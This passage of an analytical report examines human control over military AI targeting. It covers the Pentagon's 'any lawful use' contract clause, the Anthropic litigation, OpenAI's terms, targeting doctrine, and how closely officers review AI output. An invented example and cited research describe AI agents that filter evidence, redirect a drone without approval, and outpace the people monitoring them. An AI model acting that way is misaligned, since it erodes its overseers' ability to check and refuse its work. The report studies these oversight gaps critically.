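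A clause like this permits any lawful use, so it requires human involvement only where the law already does. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take precautions against harming civilians. It doesn't require anyone to read the reports that an AI agent discarded, or to spend a minimum amount of time reviewing a target nomination.

The clause may even require less than current policy does. Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, not a statute, so a use that violates it isn't necessarily unlawful. Officers are still under orders to follow the directive, but if they don't, a supplier whose contract mentions only lawful use may have no grounds under that contract to object.

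The clause has advantages for the military. Commanders don't have to check each company's list of banned uses in the middle of an operation, and Congress and the Pentagon, which answer to voters in a way that a software company doesn't, keep control of the limits. The clause is a reasonable way to decide who sets those limits, but it is very weak evidence that a person will review anything.

### The Anthropic dispute

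Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, refused to accept the clause without exceptions. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

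Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based his case largely on how the model behaves. He told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a clause requiring lawful use protects people least where the technology is newest. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

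Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026 but said other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, objected to terms stricter than the law. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that the company's leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

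On Michael's account, the human whose approval was in dispute was a company executive, not a military officer. A commander would have good reason to object to having to phone a software company during an attack, but a contract can limit autonomous weapons without giving the supplier a veto. It could require a named officer to approve each target before a strike, without exceptions, so that no one would need to ask the company for one.

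Anthropic's terms may have come close to that. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that they required humans to make any decisions on military targets. This seems to go further than a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, which would probably allow software to compile a target list if an officer approved every strike on it. The term CBS describes might not allow that. Like Stanley's phrase "every targeting decision", it leaves open whether nominating a target counts as a decision, and it doesn't specify which human decides. Still, it requires a human to decide, which "any lawful use" doesn't.

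Even a strict term of this kind was hard to check. The California order describes the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The company couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a deployed model. If an officer had let Claude choose targets, Anthropic wouldn't have known unless someone told the company.

### Where the litigation stands

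On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. The statute in that case, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the court held that Anthropic didn't fit that description. It also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court added that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI suppliers.

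On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person". The majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a specific contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation.

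The two courts also weighed the evidence differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear a refusal during active operations. The California court found what appear to be the same incidents less persuasive. It noted that the agency had been using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the military use in question. The dissenting judge in Washington thought the statute required malicious intent.

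On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not ruled, and Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, the California injunction stands, but the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

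The appeals ruling may discourage other suppliers from asking for limits. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that no company can promise safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can bring a supply-chain designation. By contrast, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces too much uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. Both concerns are plausible, but the Pentagon could have addressed its own by buying from another supplier, without using the designation.

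### OpenAI's conditional clause

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump cut Anthropic off. It published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines". One of them, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", is stated without exceptions.

The contract language is narrower. It allows "all lawful purposes" but bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban therefore applies only where some other rule already requires human control. The obvious candidate is Directive 3000.09, but it requires "appropriate" human judgment rather than human control, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the ban rarely applies. OpenAI could answer that appropriate judgment is a form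 of human control. The ban would then apply more often, but it would still require only what the directive does.

The word "independently" narrows the clause further. A model that ranks targets for an officer isn't directing a weapon independently, so the clause doesn't restrict target nomination. The clause also forbids the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions, but only those that already require a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities". Neither part requires human involvement in a step that law or policy leaves to software.

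It therefore matters which version of the policy counts. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so its systems must meet the current standards even if the Pentagon relaxes them. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) cite Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts to argue that the published wording doesn't lock in the current standards.

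The published text gives OpenAI some support, but not on human control, where it matters most. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing and verification. The sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy" and gives no date. A court might read the two sentences together, or it might conclude that the parties deliberately left the date out of the second. The question became a practical one in June 2026, when Trump ordered an update of the directive. Adding the 2023 date to the human-control sentence would have removed much of the doubt.

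OpenAI doesn't rely on this clause alone, arguing that earlier agreements depended too heavily on usage policies. That criticism is fair, given how little Anthropic could see or enforce. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud with its own safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that flag or block certain requests. It says this setup lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, and that fully autonomous weapons would need models installed on the weapons themselves. The point about autonomous weapons holds for a drone that has to fly without a connection, but it is less convincing for headquarters software that could pick targets and send orders to weapons over a network.

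The company also promises to keep "cleared OpenAI personnel in the loop". These people are its engineers and its safety and alignment researchers. The published terms do not give them the right to decide on a strike, so the phrase is not a promise of human approval.

OpenAI said it signed because the military needs strong AI models and because it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and AI companies. It also asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms. On 2 March, after further talks, OpenAI published new language on domestic surveillance. The Pentagon agreed that the limit prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through data it buys. A reader can tell what conduct these words forbid. The update contained no comparably specific limit on weapons or targeting, though it suggests that the two sides could agree on more specific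 wording within days.

### NSPM-11 and suppliers that restrict use

NSPM-11, the June 2026 White House memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, also requires agencies to end contracts with AI suppliers that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes companies that work as subcontractors. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year. They must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell Congress or the public.

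Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) and Breaking Defense both read this as an order to drop companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. They are probably right about the purpose, but the text is less direct. It directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on, or to modify one materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

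Read literally, the memorandum's description fits Anthropic rather badly. Anthropic's limits existed only as written terms, and the California court found that the company couldn't access or shut down a deployed model. OpenAI, which runs the safety software around its own models and can update it, seems closer to having the capability the memorandum describes. The Pentagon may think it approved OpenAI's arrangement when it signed the contract. In any case, a supplier that wants to require human approval of targets has to consider that officials might treat the requirement as a reason to end its contract.

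But the memorandum limits only what suppliers can impose on the military. The Pentagon can still write its own terms on human review and require suppliers to build the tools for it.

### The "unbiased AI" guidance

Pentagon contract terms for AI can be detailed. In October 2026, for example, the Pentagon issued guidance on applying the administration's "unbiased AI" principles to purchases of large language models. Under those principles, models should put factual accuracy first, acknowledge uncertainty and not slant their answers toward an ideology. MeriTalk reports that the guidance includes template wording for solicitations and contracts, and that its requirements also apply to subcontractors.

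Suppliers may have to provide their acceptable-use policies, model documentation, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that seem to break the principles. For riskier uses, contracting officials can also ask about training, evaluations and the controls that affect the model's outputs. If the Pentagon sends written notice of an apparent violation, the supplier has 15 business days to respond. The guidance treats these provisions as material contract requirements, so the Pentagon has contractual grounds to act if a supplier doesn't correct a problem.

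An official could check whether a supplier had complied by looking at the documents, the reporting channel and the date of the supplier's reply. "Any lawful use" offers nothing similar to check. The general difficulty of writing contracts about AI doesn't explain this difference, since "ideological neutrality" is at least as hard to define as an officer's approval of a target.

The comparison is limited because the guidance places duties on companies, while careful review of a draft plan is mainly the job of military staff, whom a supplier can't command. The guidance also lets officials adapt the model language to each purchase and sets no separate deadline for the whole department, so its effect will depend on the terms of individual contracts. Still, a contract can require a supplier to build software that holds a target nomination until an authorized officer accepts or rejects it, though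 the Pentagon would have to decide which officer has that authority.

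## Finding out which decisions people make

Naming the officer who must accept a target nomination, or checking an assurance about "every decision" or "final decisions", first requires a list of the decisions. For strikes, the military has already listed much of this in its targeting doctrine, which divides the work into phases and names the roles.

### The steps of a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the latest publicly available edition of the joint targeting doctrine, though the Pentagon has revised it at least twice since. It describes targeting as a cycle of six phases, some of which can overlap. The commander sets objectives and guidance, and the staff develop and prioritize targets. Planners work out which weapons or other means would suit each target, the commander decides and assigns forces, units carry out the missions, and the staff assess the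 results.

In this scheme, subordinate air, land and sea commands nominate targets. The overall commander sets the priorities and the criteria for identifying targets, and may delegate the authority to validate a target or approve the target list. Military lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Under the 2018 edition, a nominated target should also come with the nominating command's "analytical reasoning" linking the target to the effect the commander wants. If an agent wrote the nomination, an auditor should ask whether anyone in that command would defend the reasoning as their own.

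The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls targeting a "command function requiring commander oversight and involvement". It also notes that what a target does is often hard to observe, so determining it can take speculation and considerable inference. Software that infers what a building is for is therefore doing some of the hardest work in targeting.

For AI-assisted work, nine smaller steps are more useful than the six phases, because an agent can run through several steps without pausing. The steps are choosing what to search for, collecting, flagging, nominating, ranking, drafting options, approving, executing and assessing. At each step, a reader can ask who can start the action, change it, block its result and stop it partway through. A useful answer names a role, such as "the chief of targeting". "Nobody" can be a good answer too, since few people would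 want an officer to approve the translation of every intercepted message.

Public information partly shows which decisions people make when using Maven Smart System. The user selects the target and orders the strike. Between those steps, according to CSIS, an algorithm can rank the aircraft or other assets that might carry it out. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". Each person who moved a detection also had a chance to look at it, but there is no public count of how many mistakes they caught.

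The answers can also differ between deliberate and dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff know about early enough to put in a plan. Dynamic targeting covers those that turn up too late for that, usually during the current day's operations. An officer with a firm right to refuse a nomination in deliberate targeting may have no such right in dynamic targeting, so an assurance should make clear which kind it covers.

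### An invented example: 5,000 reports, 40 leads, 3 options

In this invented example, a headquarters wants to find the workshops where an enemy assembles attack drones. On Monday evening the chief of targeting types in a request for workshops in one province that could supply an attack on a port within two days. Overnight, AI agents read 5,000 reports, from intercepted calls to local news, and redirect a surveillance drone to take a second look at one town. They flag 40 buildings as leads, nominate the ten that seem strongest, rank them and draft a strike option for each of the top three.

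In the morning the commander sees three options on her screen, each with a building, a weapon and a time. Her lawyer has no objection on the facts shown. She approves the second option, an aircraft destroys the building, and the agents review the video and record a success. A week later the staff learn that the building was a repair shop for electric bicycles, which explains the deliveries of batteries and small motors. A local newspaper article about the shop was among the 5,000 reports, but an agent had set it aside as irrelevant.

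| Step | Who starts it | Who can change it | Who can refuse its result | Who can stop it midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to search for | The targeting chief writes the request, and the agents turn it into search terms | The targeting chief, for the request only | The intelligence chief, for the request only | The targeting chief |
| Collecting | The agents | The collection manager | Nobody | The collection manager, if she notices that the drone has moved |
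| Flagging | The agents | Nobody | Nobody | The targeting chief, by shutting the agents down |
| Nominating | The agents | The targeting chief, who can add a building | Nobody | The targeting chief, by shutting the agents down |
| Ranking | The agents | Nobody | Nobody | The targeting chief, by shutting the agents down |
| Drafting options | The agents | The commander's planners | The commander | The planners |
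| Approving | The commander | The commander | The commander | The commander, until the crew releases the weapon |
| Executing | The aircrew, on her order | The aircrew, within the order | The aircrew, if the scene doesn't match the order | The commander or the aircrew, until release |
| Assessing | The agents | An analyst | An analyst | An analyst |

The commander could have rejected all three options, asked for a fourth or waited a day. But nobody could refuse the results of collecting, flagging, nominating or ranking. In those steps, no person decided that batteries and small motors indicated a drone workshop, that the newspaper article didn't matter, or that the other 37 leads should stay off the commander's screen. Nobody chose which town should get a second look either, although the better pictures of that town may be why its buildings ranked so high. A different choice at any of these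 points could have changed which building the aircraft hit.

People did influence the night's work indirectly. Engineers built and tested the agents, someone approved their use, and the targeting chief worded the request. But none of them decided anything about that particular article or building.

Human staffs filter information too. A commander with fifty analysts would also have seen about three options, and a tired analyst could have thrown out the same newspaper article. The agents may even make fewer mistakes, since fifty people might have got through only a fraction of the reports. The table doesn't show which staff is more accurate, but it does show that with analysts, each "Nobody" would be a person who could have objected without being asked and could have explained the choice afterwards.

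In an article on military AI, Davit Khachatryan gives the usual view of decision-support software, that normally "nothing happens until a commander or operator approves the recommendation". This is true of the strike in the example but not of the collecting step, where a surveillance drone changed course before anyone approved anything.

Making a request in plain language can also change who decides what to flag. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that merges data from many sensors and, according to the company, sends an alert when a user-written rule is met. The person who writes the rule decides what is worth flagging, and a colleague can read the rule and dispute it. When the targeting chief asked for "workshops", the agents determined what counted as one.

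### Whether the agents selected the building

The Pentagon says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets." That would be true of the agents in the invented example if "select" means approve, because the commander chose the building, but false if it means nominate, because the agents proposed ten buildings that no person had named. Directive 3000.09's definition of target selection doesn't settle which meaning applies, because the agents did most of the identifying and the commander made the decision to engage.

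In joint doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define targeting as "selecting and prioritizing targets" and matching a response to them, which treats prioritizing as separate from selecting. A program could therefore rank every target in a theater without contradicting a denial that it selects any. A denial that it selects targets "autonomously" is narrower still, because it might not cover agents acting on an officer's request, as those in the example were.

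The distinction between nominating a target and approving a strike already matters in practice. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets in the war with Iran and gave their precise locations. If that is right, US software was nominating targets months before the Agent Network launch. Israel's military similarly uses a system called Gospel to find and evaluate buildings and infrastructure as targets, and says that an operator must always approve a strike, according to Wood and colleagues.

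Agent Network may do less than Maven did in Iran, though the Department of War says it builds on the Palantir technology that underpins Maven. Readers can fill in only a few cells of the matrix for Agent Network from the public text. According to the release, the program will undergo testing, evaluation and oversight while the Pentagon develops and fields it. These may well include a right to refuse a nomination, but the release doesn't name any role that has that right.

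A reporter can avoid arguing with the Pentagon over the verb by using the military's own words for these steps. The reporter can ask whether Agent Network nominates targets and, if so, which role can remove a nomination before it reaches the commander.

### Campaign plans and intelligence summaries

The same questions work for a campaign plan, though the steps differ. Somebody sets the aim and the assumptions. A person or software then drafts the courses of action, wargames them, scores them and writes up the result, and a commander approves one. The most important rights are usually those over the assumptions and the scoring. If the software scores saving a day as worth more than avoiding risk to a ship, the commander needs to know that, and a named planner should be able to change it. It also matters whether the commander can reject all the plans, since they may share a bad assumption.

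Plans also influence strikes. Under the 2018 doctrine, regional commands keep databases of targets that relate to their campaign plans, and can give a list to a subordinate commander when an operation begins. A plan that an AI agent drafts in peacetime could therefore affect which buildings analysts study, and so which ones the military is ready to strike a year later.

There may be no commander who approves an intelligence summary. An agent picks the sources, translates them, decides what to leave out and states how confident the reader should be. The right to refuse belongs to whoever releases the summary, if anyone does. The right to stop mostly means recalling the summary after an error, which helps little if readers have already acted. Wood and colleagues find nomination software more troubling because it lets people hand over the choice of who might live or die, but they note that software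 for processing intelligence can make the same mistakes. In the invented example, a summary that called the bicycle shop a suspected workshop would have contained the same error as the nomination, though somebody would have had one more chance to notice it.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The Pentagon hasn't released the document, although it isn't classified, so the public knows about it mainly from a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes today's systems as "human in the loop", "in which a human initiates actions". It predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

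In common usage, a human in the loop approves an action, which is different from starting one. If an officer switches on a system that finds and strikes targets for the next six hours without asking anyone, a human has initiated the action, but nobody has approved any of the strikes. If an agent searches all night without instructions, proposes a target and waits for an officer's answer, the software has started the process, but a human is in the loop in the common sense. Read literally, the doctrine's phrase fits the first system better than the second, although most people would want the reverse.

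That reading may be unfair, because Bloomberg quoted only short phrases and the full text may define "actions" more narrowly. If an action is a strike, the two meanings are nearly the same, since an officer who orders a strike both starts and approves it. But if actions include searching and moving sensors, part of the future the new chapter describes is already here, because Agent Network's agents scan continuously without a person starting each search. The Pentagon official's assurance that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions is then true only if searching isn't an action or isn't critical.

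If an announcement says that a person is "monitoring" the system, a reader also needs to ask whether that person can halt it, because a monitor who can only watch is not "on the loop" in the way that one who can halt the system is.

The doctrine also warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", so it shouldn't be presented as an order to remove people. It says algorithms can take in and analyze intelligence "at a scale and speed far exceeding human capacity". That scale and speed are the reason to buy the software, but they also make it hard to oversee. According to the doctrine, relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which Bloomberg reports the document doesn't supply. An appendix says automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". A Joint Staff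 spokesperson described the revision as the product of several years' work and listed a stronger focus on reducing civilian harm among its key changes.

The paper also predicts that AI will help check targets by comparing data from several platforms to see whether they agree. Targeting experts have told Bloomberg they hope software can compare a target with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. In the invented example, a check like that might have found the bicycle shop and given the commander a reason to refuse.

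As quoted, though, the warnings don't give anyone the authority to decide. "Exercise caution" isn't assigned to any role, whereas the 2018 edition specifies whose approval the target list needs. The 2018 edition also lets a commander depart from doctrine when she judges the circumstances exceptional. If the new edition keeps that rule, a commander could set aside even a firm requirement for human review in those circumstances.

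Some writers at the National Defense University would make the arrangement even more flexible. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that authority should shift as the pace and the risk of escalation change, with people sometimes in the loop, sometimes on it and sometimes "near" it, where they influence how the software frames a problem and what thresholds it applies. With James Giordano, she has also proposed mandatory checkpoints at defined thresholds of escalation. The two ideas can work together, but anyone checking such a system would need a separate matrix for each mode and would need to know which role can switch between modes. Annett also describes filtering information and sequencing options as ways to narrow an adversary's choices, and the agents in the invented example used both to narrow their own commander's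 choices.

### Whether interpretation has moved from people to agents

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) makes the most developed argument that a person's approval isn't enough. (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.) Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, writes about language-model agents that merge battlefield data and help manage operations. She argues that what makes these agents useful also takes judgment away from people.

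In one of her examples, about interpretation, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol has reported "a small convoy", and an intercepted message is a request for fuel for a different number of trucks. Older software would average the figures or display the most confident source. An agent could conclude that the mismatch itself means something, and report that. Another example is about initiative. Ordinary software stops for human input at points its designers fixed in advance. An agent with a record that tree shade once changed the apparent color of a certain vehicle might accept lower confidence this time, or send another sensor, without going back to the operator. Agents also break a commander's instruction into smaller goals and reorder them as conditions change, and their memory of earlier missions changes how they interpret new data.

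The argument then goes roughly as follows. People want human judgment in the use of force for reasons such as safety, accountability, and human dignity. Whatever the reason, that judgment must at least help explain the outcome. The analysis of the data usually explains why a force struck one target and not another. If agents do that analysis, human judgment no longer explains the outcome, so it fails this minimum test even when a person signs off at the end.

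Davidovic's conclusion is narrower than her title suggests, because it covers only agents based on language models, used for merging data or managing battles where people may die. She thinks human control can still reduce the risks of software that recognizes objects, so her argument doesn't apply to an analyst checking a yellow box on a Maven screen. She presents no experiments, and she acknowledges it is unclear how far militaries have gone in using language-model agents.

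She considers the objection that a human still makes the final decision, and answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man, and the officer's omission explains that outcome far more than the prosecutor's signature does. A commander who reasons from data that an AI agent chose is in the prosecutor's position.

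The analogy works well for the bicycle shop, where it shows that a final approval, however sincere, doesn't tell the public who judged what the evidence meant. But it proves less than Davidovic needs. Her test is whether human judgment is *part* of the explanation, and the prosecutor story shows only that it wasn't the *main* part. A commander who rejects two options because they are near a hospital has clearly affected the outcome. So has one who wrote guidance that put drone workshops ahead of bridges, although Davidovic would reply that the agents translate that guidance too.

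The analogy also depends on the prosecutor having no way to learn about the video. If she could have opened the police file, we would blame her more. A commander whose staff can open the discarded reports, and sometimes do, depends less on the agent than the prosecutor did on the officer. Whether the staff have the time and skill to do so is a question about review. But the argument weakens as access improves, so it can't show that final approval is meaningless in every such system.

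The other objection is that people could supervise the agents as they work. Davidovic accepts that true oversight would satisfy some of those who insist on human judgment, but she doubts that it is possible, because the agents do too much, too fast and too unpredictably for anyone to follow. The overseer would need another AI tool, which would also be interpreting. The person would then be judging whether the agents seem to be performing properly rather than whether a building is a workshop.

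Davidovic's argument is convincing about monitoring. No officer can follow an agent through 5,000 reports in real time, so an assurance that someone "monitors" such work should make a reader suspicious. The argument is less convincing about whether an officer can stop the agent, because ordinary software outside the language model can hold every nomination until an officer acts, even if the officer hasn't followed each step. Davidovic points out that a model might interpret the rules for when to consult a person, but that is a design choice, and she herself recommends building parts of the system that no language model interprets. She also extends her doubt to oversight after the event without giving much of a reason, though an investigator with a month to study one strike has a much easier job than an officer handling many at once.

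A third reply, that people exercise judgment when they build and test the agents, is the weakest. Testing can show that agents are usually right about workshops, but that isn't the same as a person judging a particular building, especially if the agent's memory has changed since the test.

Davidovic rejects a ban on such agents as unrealistic. She wants governments to stop treating human judgment as their central safeguard where it can't have any effect, and to put more work into testing and technical limits. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 raised a related worry, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

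That advice doesn't justify dropping human approval altogether, though an official could use it as an excuse to do so. Without the commander in the invented example, nobody could have refused the strike, and the agents would have been just as wrong about the batteries.

### Responsibility and decision

When pressed on human control, officials often say that commanders remain responsible. This is true and important, but it is about who is accountable after a strike, not who made the choices that led to it.

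Under the revised doctrine, commanders remain responsible whatever automated tool a force uses. They are "responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. In the invented example, the commander would answer for the bicycle shop whether her staff had spent a day checking the agents' reasoning or had not opened a single report, so her responsibility is not evidence that anyone checked.

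The rule is useful because a commander who knows she will answer for the result has a reason to ask hard questions, and the military can't blame a supplier's software for a strike she ordered. But of the purposes Davidovic lists for human judgment, the rule mainly serves that of holding someone responsible. It makes a strike safer only if the prospect of answering for it leads someone to check.

A commander may have to answer for a strike even if she committed no crime. She may be reprimanded, lose her post or have to explain herself to Congress. War crimes generally require some form of intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake often isn't one, with or without AI. Lawyers disagree about how much autonomy in weapons adds to this problem. Bo (2025) discusses it in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller.

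Agents could also make it harder to judge her decision legally. A commander's decision is generally judged on the information reasonably available to her at the time. The newspaper article about the bicycle shop was in the headquarters' own system, an agent had already read it, and she could have found it with one search if she had known to look. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the article was reasonably available to her.

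## Judging how closely people review AI output

In the invented example, the commander's staff could have reviewed the agents' work in different ways, and whether she could reasonably have found the article about the bicycle shop depends largely on which they chose. A press release could call either of the following human review, but an officer who looked up the building's address would probably have noticed the shop, while one who only read the agents' paragraph about batteries and small motors would have seen nothing wrong with it.

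Review depth is the time, information and expertise that a person brings to an AI output before accepting it. An inspector can observe four things that affect how hard an officer thinks about an output, which nobody can observe directly. These are the minutes she spent on each item, her access to the underlying evidence, her competence to judge it, and her freedom to reject the output without a penalty. An hour is of little use to a reviewer who can't open the sources, and an expert who can open them all may still approve a weak output if she would lose a promotion by rejecting it.

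### Evidence, competence and freedom to refuse

A source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that its main task was to sift through intelligence reports, summarize findings and bring up relevant information faster than an analyst could. An officer who reads such a summary can tell whether it is consistent and fits what she already knows. But she has to open the reports it cites to check whether they support it, and look at some of the reports the model set aside to find out what it omits. This checking can take hours, while reading the summary takes a minute or two.

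*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with much less serious tasks. In one, 12 employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent to order a pizza. One participant added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A glance at the cart would have revealed the mistake. In another task, participants used the agent to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe website. Five of ten attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled through the appetizer section. That error is harder to catch because the listed recipes are real, and a reviewer has to open the website to see that others are missing.

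An inspector can ask whether reviewers' screens link each claim to its source, whether their security clearances let them open that source, and how often they do.

A reviewer's competence depends partly on knowing the tool. Stanley testified to Congress in May 2026 that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, had more than 1.2 million users and had trained more than 30,000 people, or about one user in forty. That ratio is a poor measure of training for targeting, because many of those users presumably do office work and some may have learned elsewhere. A more useful figure would be the share of people approving target nominations who have trained on the tool that produces them.

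Reviewers also need to know the subject, such as what a drone workshop looks like, but even experts can rely too much on AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which they did, especially on problems slightly outside their field. The paper recommends that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge its work.

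Reviewers are less free to reject an output if doing so brings them a penalty or extra work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving an output, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. In a targeting cell, an inspector could ask whether officers are evaluated on how many nominations they process, and compare the steps for accepting and rejecting a nomination. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a written explanation, a busy officer has a reason to accept.

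Small amounts of added work like that do seem to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. It may still be worth requiring an explanation for a refusal, since others can learn from it, but then approvals should arguably require one too.

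According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, introduced in June 2026, would protect personnel who report AI misuse or safety concerns and give them confidential channels for doing so. That would help an officer who thinks the whole system is unsafe, but it might do less for one who turns down a single nomination while a general waits. She is doing her ordinary job and not reporting misuse, so her protection would have to come mostly from her own command.

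### What the figures on volume and speed measure

Officials have published figures for volume and speed, but none for how long anyone reviews a nomination. The volume and speed figures are not evidence of how closely people review nominations.

In the same testimony, Stanley wrote that Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had helped US forces hit "upwards of 13,000 targets" in "just weeks" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere he wrote that the Pentagon had reduced the time to "synchronize targeting" in Central Command's region "from weeks to hours".

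The 13,000 figure includes only targets that US forces struck, not candidates that somebody rejected. Stanley didn't specify how many of the 13,000 the software had nominated.

The two speed figures almost certainly measure different things, and Stanley didn't define either. Synchronizing targeting probably means coordinating which units strike what, and when, across the region. A "targeting timeline" might run from when a sensor detects a target to when the target appears on an officer's screen. In that case, the seconds cover only the machine's processing, and the officer could spend an hour on the target afterwards. Aaron McLean, a CBS News analyst, similarly said that algorithms build targeting packages, assign forces to strike and assess damage "nearly instantly". But if the timeline includes approval, the person who approved the strike had seconds at most. It seems more likely that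 the timeline excludes approval, because a strike normally involves several people. A legislator could find out by asking Stanley when the timeline starts and ends.

Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told CBS News in March 2026 that the military was "processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day", striking the majority of them, and could potentially turn around the next strike in under four hours. His outside estimate is the most useful of these figures for judging workload because it includes potential targets that the military didn't strike, but it doesn't measure review time either. "Processing" could mean anything from a computer sorting the candidates to a lawyer reading each file, and the four hours include work by many people and machines. If the estimate is right, a person's review of that next target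 took less than four hours, but it could have lasted anywhere from a few seconds to a few hours.

Software can speed up targeting without shortening human review. Suppose a target used to take two days, with half an hour spent reviewing the nomination and the rest spent gathering data and moving it between systems. Software that does everything except the review in seconds would cut the total to about half an hour and leave the review time unchanged. But if the same staff then handles ten times as many targets in the same reviewing hours, each review shrinks to an average of three minutes. Stanley's figures are compatible with both outcomes.

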